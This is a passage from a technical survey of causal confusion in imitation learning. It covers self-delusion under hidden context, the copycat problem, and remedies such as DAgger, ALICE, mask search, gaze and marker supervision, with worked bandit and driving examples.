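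CausIL again made fewer errors than either clone. One change reversed the relation between lactate and its measurement, a far more drastic fault than a badly calibrated device. The other restricted the test to patients who had been in intensive care for at least 12 hours and whose lactate was in the highest tenth. This changed the distribution of the hidden variable, which CausIL's policy depends on, so the theory does not guarantee CausIL's success there.

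## Context that the expert knew and the learner does not

The robot arm's learner cannot compensate for not knowing which bin is full when it places a single part. But the same bin may stay full for hours, and a learner whose camera shows parts bouncing out of it could infer which bin to avoid if its inputs include its past actions and their results.

Cloning an expert on such histories can cause a failure that *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls self-delusion. In the demonstrations, each action depends on what the expert knew, so a model that predicts the expert well uses past actions as evidence about the hidden context. When the model acts, the past actions in its input are ones it produced without access to that context, but it still uses them as evidence.

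### Two readings of one pull

Suppose a gambling machine has two arms. One pays out with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and a coin toss before each session decides which arm is the good one. The expert knows the good arm and always pulls it. The recordings of the expert's sessions contain the pulls and the payouts, but not what the expert knew. In its own first session, the learner pulls an arm at random and gets nothing.

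How likely is it that this is the good arm? Let c be the position of the good arm, a the pull and o the payout. If the expert had made the pull, Bayes' rule would give

P(c | a, o) ∝ P(c) P(a | c) P(o | a, c).

The product is 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1 if the pulled arm is the good one, and 0.5 × 0 × 0.8 = 0 if it is the bad one. The arm is therefore good with probability 1, and the missing payout was bad luck. But the learner made the pull, which makes it an intervention, and the middle factor drops out:

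P(c | do(a), o) ∝ P(c) P(o | a, c).

The products are now 0.1 and 0.4, so the arm is good with probability 0.2.

The diagrams for the two kinds of session show where the factor goes. C is the good arm, A1 and A2 are the first two pulls, and O1 is the first payout.

```
Expert's session     C → A1    C → O1    A1 → O1    C → A2
Learner's session              C → O1    A1 → O1    A1 → A2    O1 → A2
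```

The learner does not know C, so C does not influence its first pull (there is no arrow C → A1). In the expert's recordings, C influences both pulls (A1 ← C → A2), and the first perfectly predicts the second. A clone trained on these recordings therefore keeps pulling whichever arm it pulled first, regardless of what the machine pays.

A learner that treats its pulls as interventions can instead pick a context at random, weighted by how probable each one currently is, and act as the expert would in that context. Ortega and colleagues point out that this is Thompson sampling, a well-known way to balance trying out options against using the best one so far. The table gives each learner's chance of pulling the good arm.

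| Pull | Own pulls treated as the expert's | Own pulls treated as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 50% |
| 2nd | 50% | 68% |
| 3rd | 50% | 76% |
| 5th | 50% | 87% |
| 10th | 50% | 97% |

Removing past pulls from the learner's inputs would not help, because the learner can't interpret a payout without knowing which arm produced it. It needs its past actions only to interpret the payouts that followed them.

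Removing noise from the recorded actions does not help either. The method of Shao and colleagues aims to predict the expert's intended action as accurately as possible from the recorded history, but that history was produced by an expert who knew the context. In the two-arm game, a policy that achieved this would repeat the first pull.

### Experts who make mistakes

The expert in the two-arm game never errs, so no number of losses can change the clone's choice. When the expert is fallible, rewards can counteract the clone's mistake of treating its own actions as evidence of which arm is best. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a five-arm game in which the best arm pays 75% of the time and the others pay 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

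The expert is six times as likely to pull a given arm if it is the best one as if it is not. A pull is three times as likely to yield no payout if the arm is not the best. A learner that treats its own pulls as the expert's multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is the best by six for the pull and divides them by three for the missing payout, so each unpaid pull doubles that arm's odds against each of the others.

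Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each kind of learner. The learner that treated its actions as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of its runs, and in one it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and got five payouts. The learner that treated its actions as interventions was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three of its runs.

Those learners used the exact probabilities. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) instead trained a neural network with a memory on the same game, using new demonstrations throughout training. Over ten training runs, the network's choices closely matched the choices given by the formula that treats past actions as evidence. The network had learned to predict the expert about as well as possible, so more data would not have helped.

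How much harm this does depends on how reliable the expert and the feedback are. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) varied both in a five-arm game and checked two learners after 2,000 pulls. The learner that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert at every setting where the feedback carried any information. The other learner, which misread its own pulls, matched the expert at some settings and failed at others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it repeated its first arm and was right in a fifth of sessions, the rate expected by chance. Both learners were formulas that already contained the true probabilities, so the experiment isolates the effect of misreading one's own actions.

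For two arms, the boundary is easy to calculate, though the paper does not do so. Suppose the expert pulls the wrong arm with probability e, and the feedback is wrong with probability f, both below one half. Consider a learner that is almost certain of the wrong arm and imitates the expert's error rate too. On average, each pull adds

(1 − 2e) log((1 − e)/e)

to the log odds of the wrong arm because the learner misreads its own action, and the feedback subtracts

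(1 − 2f) log((1 − f)/f).

The first quantity is larger whenever the expert errs less often than the feedback (e < f), and the learner can then remain stuck on the wrong arm indefinitely. With the original payouts, f is 0.2, and a clone of an expert who never errs pulls the good arm half of the time. A clone of an expert who errs 30% of the time does better, eventually pulling the good arm 70% of the time.

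### Expert labels on the learner's own sessions

If the expert is available during training, counterfactual teaching, as Ortega and colleagues call it, is a direct remedy. The learner predicts what the expert would do and samples its action from that prediction. The expert, who knows the context, then names the action they would have taken, and training moves the learner's prediction towards that action. The session continues from the action the learner actually took.

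The learner chose its past actions in these sessions without knowing the context, so those actions are evidence about the expert's answer only through their results. Ordinary supervised training then produces a policy that treats past actions as interventions.

The procedure resembles an older algorithm, DAgger, which also asks an expert to label the situations that the learner reaches. DAgger was designed to handle covariate shift, and would be largely unnecessary if a clone predicted the expert perfectly. But Ortega and colleagues note that when context is hidden, the error remains no matter how much data the learner has or how flexible its network is.

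Demonstrations alone cannot provide this kind of training. Suppose the expert pulled the left arm in a recorded session and the learner, replaying it, chooses the right arm. The recording does not show what the right arm would have paid. Switching to a recording that begins with the right arm does not help, because the right arm was the good one in that session. The problem would remain even with recordings of every possible sequence of pulls and payouts.

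Swamy and colleagues describe a choice between off-policy and on-policy imitation. Off-policy methods, such as behavioural cloning, train only on histories that the expert produced. On-policy methods also use histories that the learner produces. In DAgger, the expert labels these histories, while adversarial imitation uses them without expert labels.

Hidden context makes early mistakes unavoidable, so what matters is whether the learner can recover from them. Swamy and colleagues prove that an on-policy learner's average loss per step, in the long run, is at most

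ε × H,

where ε measures the error that remains late in an episode, and H is the most it can cost the expert to recover from one mistake. For off-policy methods, their limit is the sum of all the errors in the episode, including the early ones.

They show why the sum matters with a walk along a cliff, in which the learner steps off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). The error rate shrinks towards zero, but the chance of still being on the cliff after T steps is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ and so on, which equals 1/(T + 1). The learner almost certainly falls in the end. (This example has no hidden context, so it illustrates the cost of early mistakes and not self-delusion.)

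Swamy and colleagues also trained networks on two simulated robots. On Half Cheetah, the expert knew a target speed that changed between episodes, and the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. On Ant, the learner saw the target speed only from step 200. Cloning performed worse when the network received the last five steps of history. With DAgger, history did not cause a sharp drop in performance, and it eventually helped the network predict the expert's actions.

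These results fit the theory, but they do not separate self-delusion from other causes of error. DAgger used as much computation as cloning, but it also received expert labels for nine rounds of new practice, which would have reduced ordinary covariate shift as well. A clone that is given a history can also copy its previous action when nothing is hidden from it, which is a different fault.

### Inferring the context from its effects

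An expert is often unavailable during training. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice. A car without the forecast could treat its own high speed as a sign that the road is not icy. Their method needs no further help from the expert, but the learner must be able to practise in the environment:

1. The learner acts in the environment, and a model learns to infer the context from how each state followed from the previous state and action. The learner does not know the context, so its choice of action gives no clue to it, and the model cannot learn to rely on that choice.
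2. The trained model estimates the context in each of the expert's recordings.
3. A policy learns to imitate the expert, with the estimated context as an extra input.
4. In use, the learner updates its estimate after each step and acts on it.

Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings alone can be enough under much stronger conditions. There must be infinitely many recordings, and in each one the context must stay fixed and every combination of state and action must occur infinitely often. The two-arm game violates the last condition, because the expert never pulls the bad arm. The recordings therefore do not show that the bad arm pays 20% of the time, which a learner needs to know to calculate the probability of 0.2. The learner has to find this out from practice or from somebody who knows the machine.

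In the five-arm game, the method came very close to the best policy that treats past actions as interventions. Vuorio and colleagues then tried three control tasks. In the first, a lunar lander's left and right engine controls might be swapped. Half Cheetah again had a hidden target speed, and Ant had to run to a hidden goal, given a noisy hint about its direction and distance. They plot the rewards, averaged over five or six training runs, but don't list the values.

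Plain cloning with a memory did much worse than a clone trained with knowledge of the context. DAgger approached that clone's performance in all three tasks. The new method matched DAgger in two tasks and came close in the third. The experimenters had added randomness to the environments so that the expert's actions would reveal more about the context than the environment's responses would. The experiments therefore show that the fault can ruin a policy in more complex tasks, but they do not measure how often it does.

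Adversarial imitation did worse than the theory of Swamy and colleagues might suggest. It did better than plain cloning in the lunar lander but worse on both robots, even with four times as much practice data per training step as the other methods. Vuorio and colleagues conclude that the approach can solve the problem in theory but is hard to train.

All of these remedies depend on feedback that reveals the context. Three conditions matter:

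- **The context has to last.** The full bin stays full, but the tail light that the motorway driver watched can change from one moment to the next. Swamy and colleagues observe that the learner cannot improve its estimate if the context keeps changing and each value shows its effect for only one step.

- **The context has to affect something the learner observes.** If the feedback in the bandit game is wrong exactly half of the time, no method can find the good arm. The learner's actions also have to produce the relevant evidence. A car that never brakes may learn little about the ice, and Vuorio and colleagues point out that their learner does not deliberately explore in order to identify the context quickly.

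- **Early mistakes have to be recoverable.** A bad pull costs one payout, whereas the first sign of ice may be a crash.

Even when all three conditions hold, the learner matches the expert only in its long-run average. The π-backdoor criterion requires an exact match, and the two-arm game does not meet it because the learner's first pull is right only half the time.

### Language models that continue their own text

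A language model's input also mixes text that people wrote with text that the model produced. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine a model that names "Maxwell" as the author of a research paper without having information about who wrote it. That statement then becomes part of the model's input. People who write such statements usually know the answer, so the model may continue as if its guess were correct.

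Whether further training helps depends on the feedback in the new data, which is why Ortega and colleagues and Douglas and colleagues appear to disagree. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's output to its training text and training again will only confirm its errors. Adding the Maxwell guess to the corpus, for example, does not add a correction. Douglas and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their real results removes self-delusion. If the learner in the two-arm game recorded its own random pulls and their payouts, the new data would show that a first pull pays half the time, not 80% of the time.

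They also describe a related fault, in which the hidden variable is the actor's skill. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half of the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. If a model learns from players who choose at random, only a third of the winning games in its data begin with a diamond. When asked to play like a winner, the model therefore begins with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always follow a first diamond with two more and win.

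Retraining the policy on its own games gradually corrects this, because its opening diamonds now always lead to a win. The share of winning games that begin with a diamond rises to a half, then two-thirds, then four-fifths. Douglas and colleagues report that, in simple games with synthetic data, retraining also reduced both faults in Decision Transformers, networks that choose actions to fit a requested result. They suggest that training chatbots on their own outputs with human feedback may help for the same reason, but they did not test this on a chatbot.

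More recent experiments on language models give indirect evidence. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma2 models text descriptions of a ten-arm bandit game and a history of randomly chosen pulls, with the last pull repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent past action 96% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it favoured the best arm it had already tried and left others unexplored.

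Schmied and colleagues suspect that the copying comes from supervised pre-training, and they compare it to the copying seen in cloned policies. Self-delusion could explain it, but so could a tendency of small language models to continue any repeated pattern, whether or not the pattern suggests that whoever produced it knew something. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it did not vary who had supposedly made the pulls.

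Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning and actions made them explore more. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that in similar games, language models trained by reinforcement learning, or by supervised learning on expert play, earned more overall than the original models. But they were also more likely to stop exploring too early and fail badly. Some of them had learned to imitate UCB, a standard algorithm that uses no privileged information about which arm is best, so hidden context cannot explain every case of early commitment.

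*Pigeonholing* (2026) includes both a model's own earlier replies and a user's suggested solutions among the kinds of context that can lead the model into mistakes. Since a misleading suggestion from someone else can have a similar effect, an error that follows a model's earlier reply does not by itself establish self-delusion.

None of these three papers tests self-delusion directly. A direct test would give a model the same history twice, once as its own actions and once as an informed expert's, and check whether it draws different conclusions. Repeating the test before and after reinforcement learning would show whether that training reduces the fault. The experiments of Swamy and colleagues and of Vuorio and colleagues date from 2022 and use simulations, so they don't show how far the history-conditioned robot policies of 2025 and 2026 have the same fault.

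## Inputs that pass the graphical test and still mislead

Unlike the learner in the two-arm game, the driving policy misled by the dashboard light had all the information the expert used. The light passes the π-backdoor test as long as the pedestrian is also an input, and the exact probability of braking given both does not depend on the light. But a trained network only estimates that probability, and the recordings may contain little evidence about cases where a pedestrian is present and the light is off, or the reverse.

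### Why the recordings barely settle the matter

Suppose a driver brakes exactly when there is a hazard ahead. A hazard is present in half of the recorded frames, and it appears or disappears between consecutive frames 5% of the time. The brake light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier, so it matches the present action in 95% of frames.

The hazard and the light disagree in 500 of 10,000 frames. In about 250 of those, a hazard has just appeared and the light is still off. Only these 500 frames can distinguish a policy that responds to the road from one that responds to the light, because both policies are right in the other 9,500. Recording at twice the frame rate would give 20,000 frames but still only 500 disagreements, because hazards would not appear or disappear more often.

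A network that could recognise every hazard would still do best by watching the road, since that would be right in all 10,000 frames. Now suppose it recognises hazards correctly only 90% of the time, with independent errors from frame to frame. If it sees a hazard while the light is off, the odds are 19 to 1 against braking based on the light (95% against 5%) and 9 to 1 for braking based on the image. Combined, they are about 2 to 1 against braking. The light also outweighs the image when the light is on and the network sees no hazard. A network that returns the most likely action therefore always repeats the last one, so a car that starts with its brakes off never brakes.

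| Rule for choosing the action | Matches the driver in the recordings | Right action on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the image | 90% | 90% |
| Repeat the last action | 95% | 50% |
| Draw from the exact probabilities given the image | 82% | 82% |
| Draw from the exact probabilities given the image and the light | 93% | 82% |

The last two rows show policies that choose actions at random in the right proportions. The light raises their match with the recordings by 11 percentage points but does not improve their driving.

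The network acts against the light only if its accuracy at recognising hazards exceeds the rate at which successive actions agree. At 97% accuracy, it would brake for hazards. Doubling the frame rate would then raise the agreement rate to 97.5%, and the same network would go back to repeating its previous action.

The inputs passed the graphical test because the designer drew the hazard as something the learner observes, but the network uses its own reading of the image. If we draw that reading as a separate variable, the hazard influences the reading, the driver's action and the outcome, and conditioning on the reading does not block the path through the hazard. A poorly perceived cause is in effect hidden, as the road's grip was when the sensor measured it badly.

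### Confounding or covariate shift

Researchers disagree about what to call this failure. De Haan and colleagues describe it as confounding by the previous state and action. These influence everything the learner now observes, so a nuisance variable such as the light becomes correlated with the expert's next action. On this account, the learner has misidentified the causes of the expert's behaviour and needs to find the right ones.

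Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, object that nothing in this picture is hidden. The state and the action are confounded only if P(a | s) differs from P(a | do(s)), and they found no such difference in the cases de Haan and colleagues studied. With unlimited data covering every situation, plain cloning would recover the expert's policy. They attribute the failure to limited data or to a network that cannot represent the expert's policy. They argue that feedback makes the failure worse, because the learner's own actions often lead it into the situations where its errors are concentrated. Swamy and colleagues agree that there is "no actual confound" in those cases, only a high degree of covariate shift.

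Spencer and colleagues are right by the usual definition of a hidden confounder, and the graphical test gives the same answer, since it passes the inputs. But their explanation doesn't show that the network has learned the right causes. De Haan and colleagues consider causal models in which only some of the inputs influence the expert's action. They prove that, assuming faithfulness, any such model that correctly predicts the expert's response to every intervention on the inputs must have the right causal arrows. Unlimited data with full coverage would supply those predictions, but ordinary recordings do not, because they contain few moments in which the light and the road indicate different actions.

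The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the problem is a wrong choice of causes, one should find and remove the nuisance variables, whereas if it is covariate shift, one can keep the inputs and change which situations the learner trains on. Spencer and colleagues accept that a truly unobserved confounder would cause poor performance even with infinite data, so the methods for hidden noise and hidden context are still needed under either account.

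### Three regimes of difficulty

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes by whether the learner's network can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert visits the situations the learner will reach.

In the easy regime, some setting of the network reproduces the expert exactly. For this regime, "Feedback in Imitation Learning: The Three Regimes of Covariate Shift" recommends collecting as much data as possible and using a sufficiently flexible network. It suggests that the standard benchmarks belong here. Trained on 25 demonstrations, plain clones scored 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554, and 4,605 on Half Cheetah against 4,487. On Ant, the clone scored 3,353 against 4,186, with a large spread between runs. The paper also reports reasonable results from repeating experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak, this time with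 stronger optimisation and different networks. That fits the driving example, in which a modest improvement in reading the image switches the policy from relying on the light to relying on the road.

In the hard regime, the learner cannot reproduce the expert and can reach situations that the expert never visits. A careful driver always brakes early, so the recordings contain no frame in which the car is moving at full speed with a pedestrian two metres ahead. If the learner gets into that situation, it has no example of what to do. If its error rate per step on the demonstrations is ε, its total error over T steps can grow as T²ε, because one mistake can lead to more throughout the rest of the episode. Reducing this to the order of Tε requires further access to the expert.

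The intermediate regime, which Spencer and colleagues call Goldilocks, also has a network that cannot match the expert, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the learner and the expert encounter the same situation, and u the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Cloning then loses at most

min(T C u ε, T² ε).

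With T = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, the limit in the hard regime is 1,000, so every step might be wrong. If C is 20, the limit is 20.

The driving example belongs in the Goldilocks regime, with C = 20. A hazard appears with the light off in 2.5% of recorded frames, but the car that never brakes is in that situation half of the time. Spencer and colleagues propose weighting each recorded frame by how often its situation occurs under the learned policy divided by how often it occurs in the recordings. A hazard with the light off then gets a weight of 20, and frames with the light on get zero weight because this car never brakes. With these weights, repeating the last action is wrong 50% of the time and following the image is wrong 10% of the time, so training now favours the better policy.

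Changing the policy changes the situations it meets, and so the weights. The method, ALICE, therefore alternates between running the current policy in a simulator and retraining it on the reweighted demonstrations. With accurate weights, the upper bound on the loss falls to T u ε, or 1 in the numerical example, without querying the expert again. Other versions of ALICE compare the states that follow the learner's actions with those that follow the expert's. The support for ALICE is mainly theoretical, because plain cloning did so well on the benchmarks that there was almost no room to show an improvement.

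### Searching for the causes with masks

De Haan and colleagues keep the demonstrations as they are and look for inputs to remove. Each of the n inputs may or may not influence the expert, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of inputs that do. They train a single network to imitate the expert using any of these sets. At each training step, they choose a random mask, set the masked inputs to zero and give the network the mask along with the remaining inputs.

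They then test masks in one of two ways. If the task has a score, the learner runs the policy with one mask for a whole episode and records the total reward. A linear regression of reward on the masks gives each input a weight, and later episodes favour masks that include inputs with high weights. After the last episode, the learner keeps the most probable mask. The regression matters because 30 inputs allow about a billion masks, too many to try one by one.

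If an expert is available instead, the learner collects states by running a mixture of the masked policies and picks the states where those policies disagree most. The expert says what to do in these states, and the learner gives more weight to masks whose policies predict the expert's answers. In the driving example, the most informative frames to ask about would be those where the hazard and the light imply different actions.

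On MountainCar and Hopper, testing by reward and testing by asking the expert both found the correct inputs. Testing by reward took tens of episodes, far fewer than adversarial imitation needed on Hopper. Asking the expert led to higher rewards than DAgger with the same number of questions. DAgger needed hundreds of questions on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

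Images are harder to test because no single pixel is a cause. De Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each Atari frame into 30 or 50 numbers, hoping that each number would describe one aspect of the scene. Testing by reward then removed the harm done by the planted digit in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro, although the compression itself lowered reward somewhat. Querying the expert did not help on these games, and De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement with the expert does not predict reward well enough.

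They also tested inputs that mix causes with nuisance variables, by scrambling MountainCar's three inputs with a fixed rotation. The reward fell from −137 to −145 for testing by episodes and from −140 to −165 for testing by questions. No mask can remove the previous action from such inputs without also removing part of the state. Masking also doesn't help with the car that stays stopped, because it would remove the car's speed, which the policy needs.

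### Labelling the learner's own runs

DAgger changes the training situations and leaves the inputs alone. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Run it, possibly letting the expert take some of the actions. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes this mixture as βπ* + (1 − β)π̂, where π* is the expert, π̂ the learner and β the expert's share, which can vary between rounds.
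3. Ask the expert for the right action in every state visited.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The driving example shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose each round adds as many frames as the original recordings contained. In the first round the car never brakes, so the light stays off, and the driver labels half of the new frames "brake". When there is a hazard and the light is off, the retrained network's probability of braking is 83%, up from 32%, so the car brakes. But the data still contain hardly any frames in which the light is on and the road is clear, so the car never releases the brake. The second round is full of such frames, and after it the car both brakes and releases the brake according to the image.

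Both inputs are still there after these two rounds. The light has simply stopped being a better guide than the image.

This approach requires an expert who can answer questions throughout training. Spencer and colleagues point out that people find it hard to give quick, accurate commands for a vehicle that doesn't respond to them. De Haan and colleagues note that it may be unacceptable to put a human driver in the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy creates. In those cases, a designer has to use recordings, a simulator or another source of information.

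### The copycat problem

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) deals with one nuisance variable, the expert's previous action. A policy can often infer this action from two successive observations, even if it isn't given as an input. Wen, Lin and colleagues expect what they call the copycat problem when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the observation history reveals them.

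One way to test whether a policy is copying its past actions is to train a separate small network to predict its next action from its previous nine actions alone. A copying policy should be easier to predict than the expert, and the clone was easier to predict on all six simulated robots tested. For Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. The more predictable the clone's actions were relative to the expert's, the lower its reward tended to be. The test requires recordings of the clone in action, but no reward and no further help from the expert.

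To address this, Wen and colleagues split the policy into an encoder, which summarises the history, and a decoder, which chooses an action from the summary. They train a third network, the adversary, to predict the previous action from the summary, and they train the encoder to make that prediction fail. Removing all information about the previous action would hurt the decoder, which has to predict the expert's current action, because the two actions are usually similar. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the current action too. Hiding what the two actions have in common then does not make the adversary's prediction worse, so the encoder removes only the information about the previous action that the current one does not share. They also penalise unnecessary information in the summary.

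The table gives average rewards. The learners saw joint positions but not velocities or external forces, both of which the expert could use.

| | Hopper | Walker2d | Half Cheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, latest observation only | 275 | 363 | −38 | 587 |
| Clone, two observations | 293 | 592 | 820 | 565 |
| Adversary without the current action | 322 | 1,310 | 795 | 607 |
| Adversary with the current action | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 | 671 |
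| DAgger | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 | 812 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 | 4,963 |

DAgger used 1,000 expert queries on the first three robots and 500,000 on Humanoid. The adversarial method used only recordings, yet came close to DAgger on Hopper and Half Cheetah. Giving the adversary the current action as input made a large difference on those two robots and none on Walker2d. Discarding all the history was a poor solution because a single observation doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

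The Hopper results also show that held-out loss can rank policies badly. The plain clone with two observations had a prediction error of 0.00089 and a reward of 293. Adding the conditioned adversary without the penalty on the summary raised the error more than tenfold, to 0.00948, but also raised the reward to 683.

Wen and colleagues also tried the mask search, with 100 episodes of practice. It scored 145 on Hopper, less than the plain clone. They attribute this to the compressed representation, which did not separate the relevant aspects of these histories. The adversarial method requires the designer to know that the previous action causes the problem, and its improvement on tasks with images was not yet significant. The experiments also do not isolate the failure that occurs with admissible inputs, because the learners lacked some of what the expert observed.

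### Varying the starting state

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) look for nuisance variables without using a reward or querying the expert. Their method relies on the experimenter controlling how each demonstration begins.

Suppose someone sets the starting state at random, for example the angle of a pole that the expert has to balance on a cart. Any input the expert uses should reflect that state, and the expert's next few actions should depend on it. A light that shows the previous action is unrelated to the new angle in the first frame, because the expert has not acted yet. The method therefore tests each input by checking whether some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that input in the first frame and to an action soon afterwards. If no part is related to both, the method masks the input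 for the whole task.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, given unlimited demonstrations, the method almost never masks an input that influences the expert. They assume that the expert follows the same rule at every step, reacts within a known number of steps, and uses only observations that derive from the underlying state. The proof does not guarantee that the method masks every input that has no influence on the expert. A nuisance variable that reflects the starting state can pass both checks and remain unmasked. The method would also correctly keep the stalled car's speed, but the policy could still misuse it.

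They tested the method on the balancing pole and on a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target, with the previous action displayed in a corner of the image. The method did much better than plain cloning on both tasks. On the pole, it performed almost as well as a clone whose designer had covered that corner by hand. It still fell short of that standard on the arm, probably because the network that compressed the images had not fully separated the display from the rest of the scene.

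The experimenter has to know the true starting state and be able to vary it widely. That is easy in a simulator and feasible for a robot at a table, but harder for a car in traffic.

### Where the expert looks

People often look at whatever they are reacting to, so an eye tracker can record information about the causes of an expert's actions. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) turns the recorded gaze into a map of each image that is brightest where the expert was looking and fainter where they looked shortly before or afterwards. Training adds a penalty to the ordinary cloning loss when the activity in the network's last image-processing layer differs from this map. The finished policy does not need the eye tracker.

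They recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. The gaze penalty raised scores over plain cloning by an average of 27.1% when the previous action appeared in the image and 13.0% when it did not. In two games where they varied the amount of gaze data, the method still worked reasonably well with a fifth of it.

The average hides large differences between games in how much each method's score falls when the action is planted. In Demon Attack, planting it lowered the plain clone's score by 64% and the gaze-trained policy's by 61%, so the penalty improved play but left the harm almost as large. In Frostbite, the plain clone lost 40% and the gaze-trained policy 15%.

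They also collected 71 minutes of driving in the CARLA simulator, where the gains in driving score were 8.2% on routes from the recordings and 8.5% on new ones. They trained only one model per method, so chance could account for some of these gains.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that their method is not designed for the copycat problem. Gaze data can discourage a network from using a digit in the corner of the image, but a driver's gaze on the road ahead doesn't indicate that the network should ignore how the road moved between two frames. The researchers also accept that distractions attract people's gaze. If a driver checks the speedometer only occasionally, the gaze data might be too sparse to mark it as relevant, although the penalty only discourages the network from using an area and does not blank it out.

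### What the teacher marks

A teacher can also tell the robot directly which objects matter. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) consider a robot arm that learns to fetch a coffee cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands beside the cup. The robot may learn to reach next to the bowl, and then fail when someone takes the bowl away. In their method, the teacher attaches physical markers to the relevant objects and describes the task, for example "pick up the cup". The robot uses both to filter its camera images into a small set of features, from which it learns its policy. After training, it no longer needs the markers or the description.

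Dai and colleagues compared this with methods that rely on altered images, object detection or pre-trained vision-language models. In simulation and on a real arm, their robots succeeded more often, especially in situations not covered by the demonstrations. In a study with human teachers, marking the objects did not lengthen the teaching overall, because the robot needed fewer demonstrations.

The obvious risk is that a teacher forgets something. Dai and colleagues note that subconscious visual cues are hard to put into words, which is one reason they also use markers.

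Gaze and markers, like the expert's answers in the mask search, show what the expert used. In the motorway example with the hidden tail light, the learner needed the speed of the car in front, which the driver had ignored. A method that removes whatever the expert ignored could therefore turn an admissible set into an inadmissible one. Testing masks by reward avoids this mistake if the reward measures the outcome one cares about.

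| Remedy | What it needs besides demonstrations | Risk of losing a useful input |
|---|---|---|
| Mask search by reward | Practice runs and a score for each | A mask removes mixed inputs whole |
| Mask search by questions | Practice runs and an expert on call | As above, and it drops inputs the expert ignored |
| DAgger | Practice runs and an expert on call | None |
| ALICE | A simulator | None |
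| Adversary against copying | Nothing | Large if the adversary lacks the current action |
| Varied starting states | Control and knowledge of the starting state | Small if the assumptions hold |
| Gaze | An eye tracker during the demonstrations | Moderate, since the penalty only discourages use |
| Markers and words | Extra work by the teacher | High for anything the teacher leaves out |

### An order of checks

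The graphical test comes first because none of these remedies is designed to supply a cause missing from the recordings. If the inputs pass, a practitioner can train one policy with the suspect input and one without it, then compare their performance in use as well as their held-out loss. Some runs should use changed conditions, since the misleading compass in the mazes did no visible harm under the training conditions. Spencer and colleagues recommend judging a new method against carefully trained cloning and DAgger rather than against a random policy and the expert. If an expert can answer questions for a while, a DAgger policy shows how much the same network can improve.

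A poor result in use does not show which input is responsible, so the next step is to change one input and hold the others fixed. For the dashboard light, that means showing the policy the same road with the light on and off, and then the same light with and without a pedestrian. If only the light changes the action, the policy is copying. If neither does, the fault lies elsewhere. The results are harder to interpret when inputs are physically linked. An image of a moving road never occurs with a speed of zero, so a policy's response to that combination may be a poor guide to its behaviour in traffic.

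The next step is to test the simplest explanation by trying a larger network or more varied recordings. If either makes the policy respond to the pedestrian, the problem was in the easy regime and needs no special method. Adding more hours of the same kind of driving is a poor test, as the stalled cars in CARLA showed.

If the policy still copies, designers can remove an input that carries nothing the learner needs, such as the light. They should keep an input that the learner needs but misuses, such as speed or a history of positions, and change the training instead. They can use DAgger if an expert can answer questions, ALICE if there is a good simulator, and the adversary against copying if there are only recordings. When the misleading feature is a background that accompanies one motion, as on the bookshelf, rebalancing the demonstrations may be enough.

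After any remedy, testers should repeat the same change to the same input and check whether the policy can get the same information elsewhere. Covering the dashboard light, for example, removes one record of the last action, but two successive camera frames may still show that the car is slowing down.
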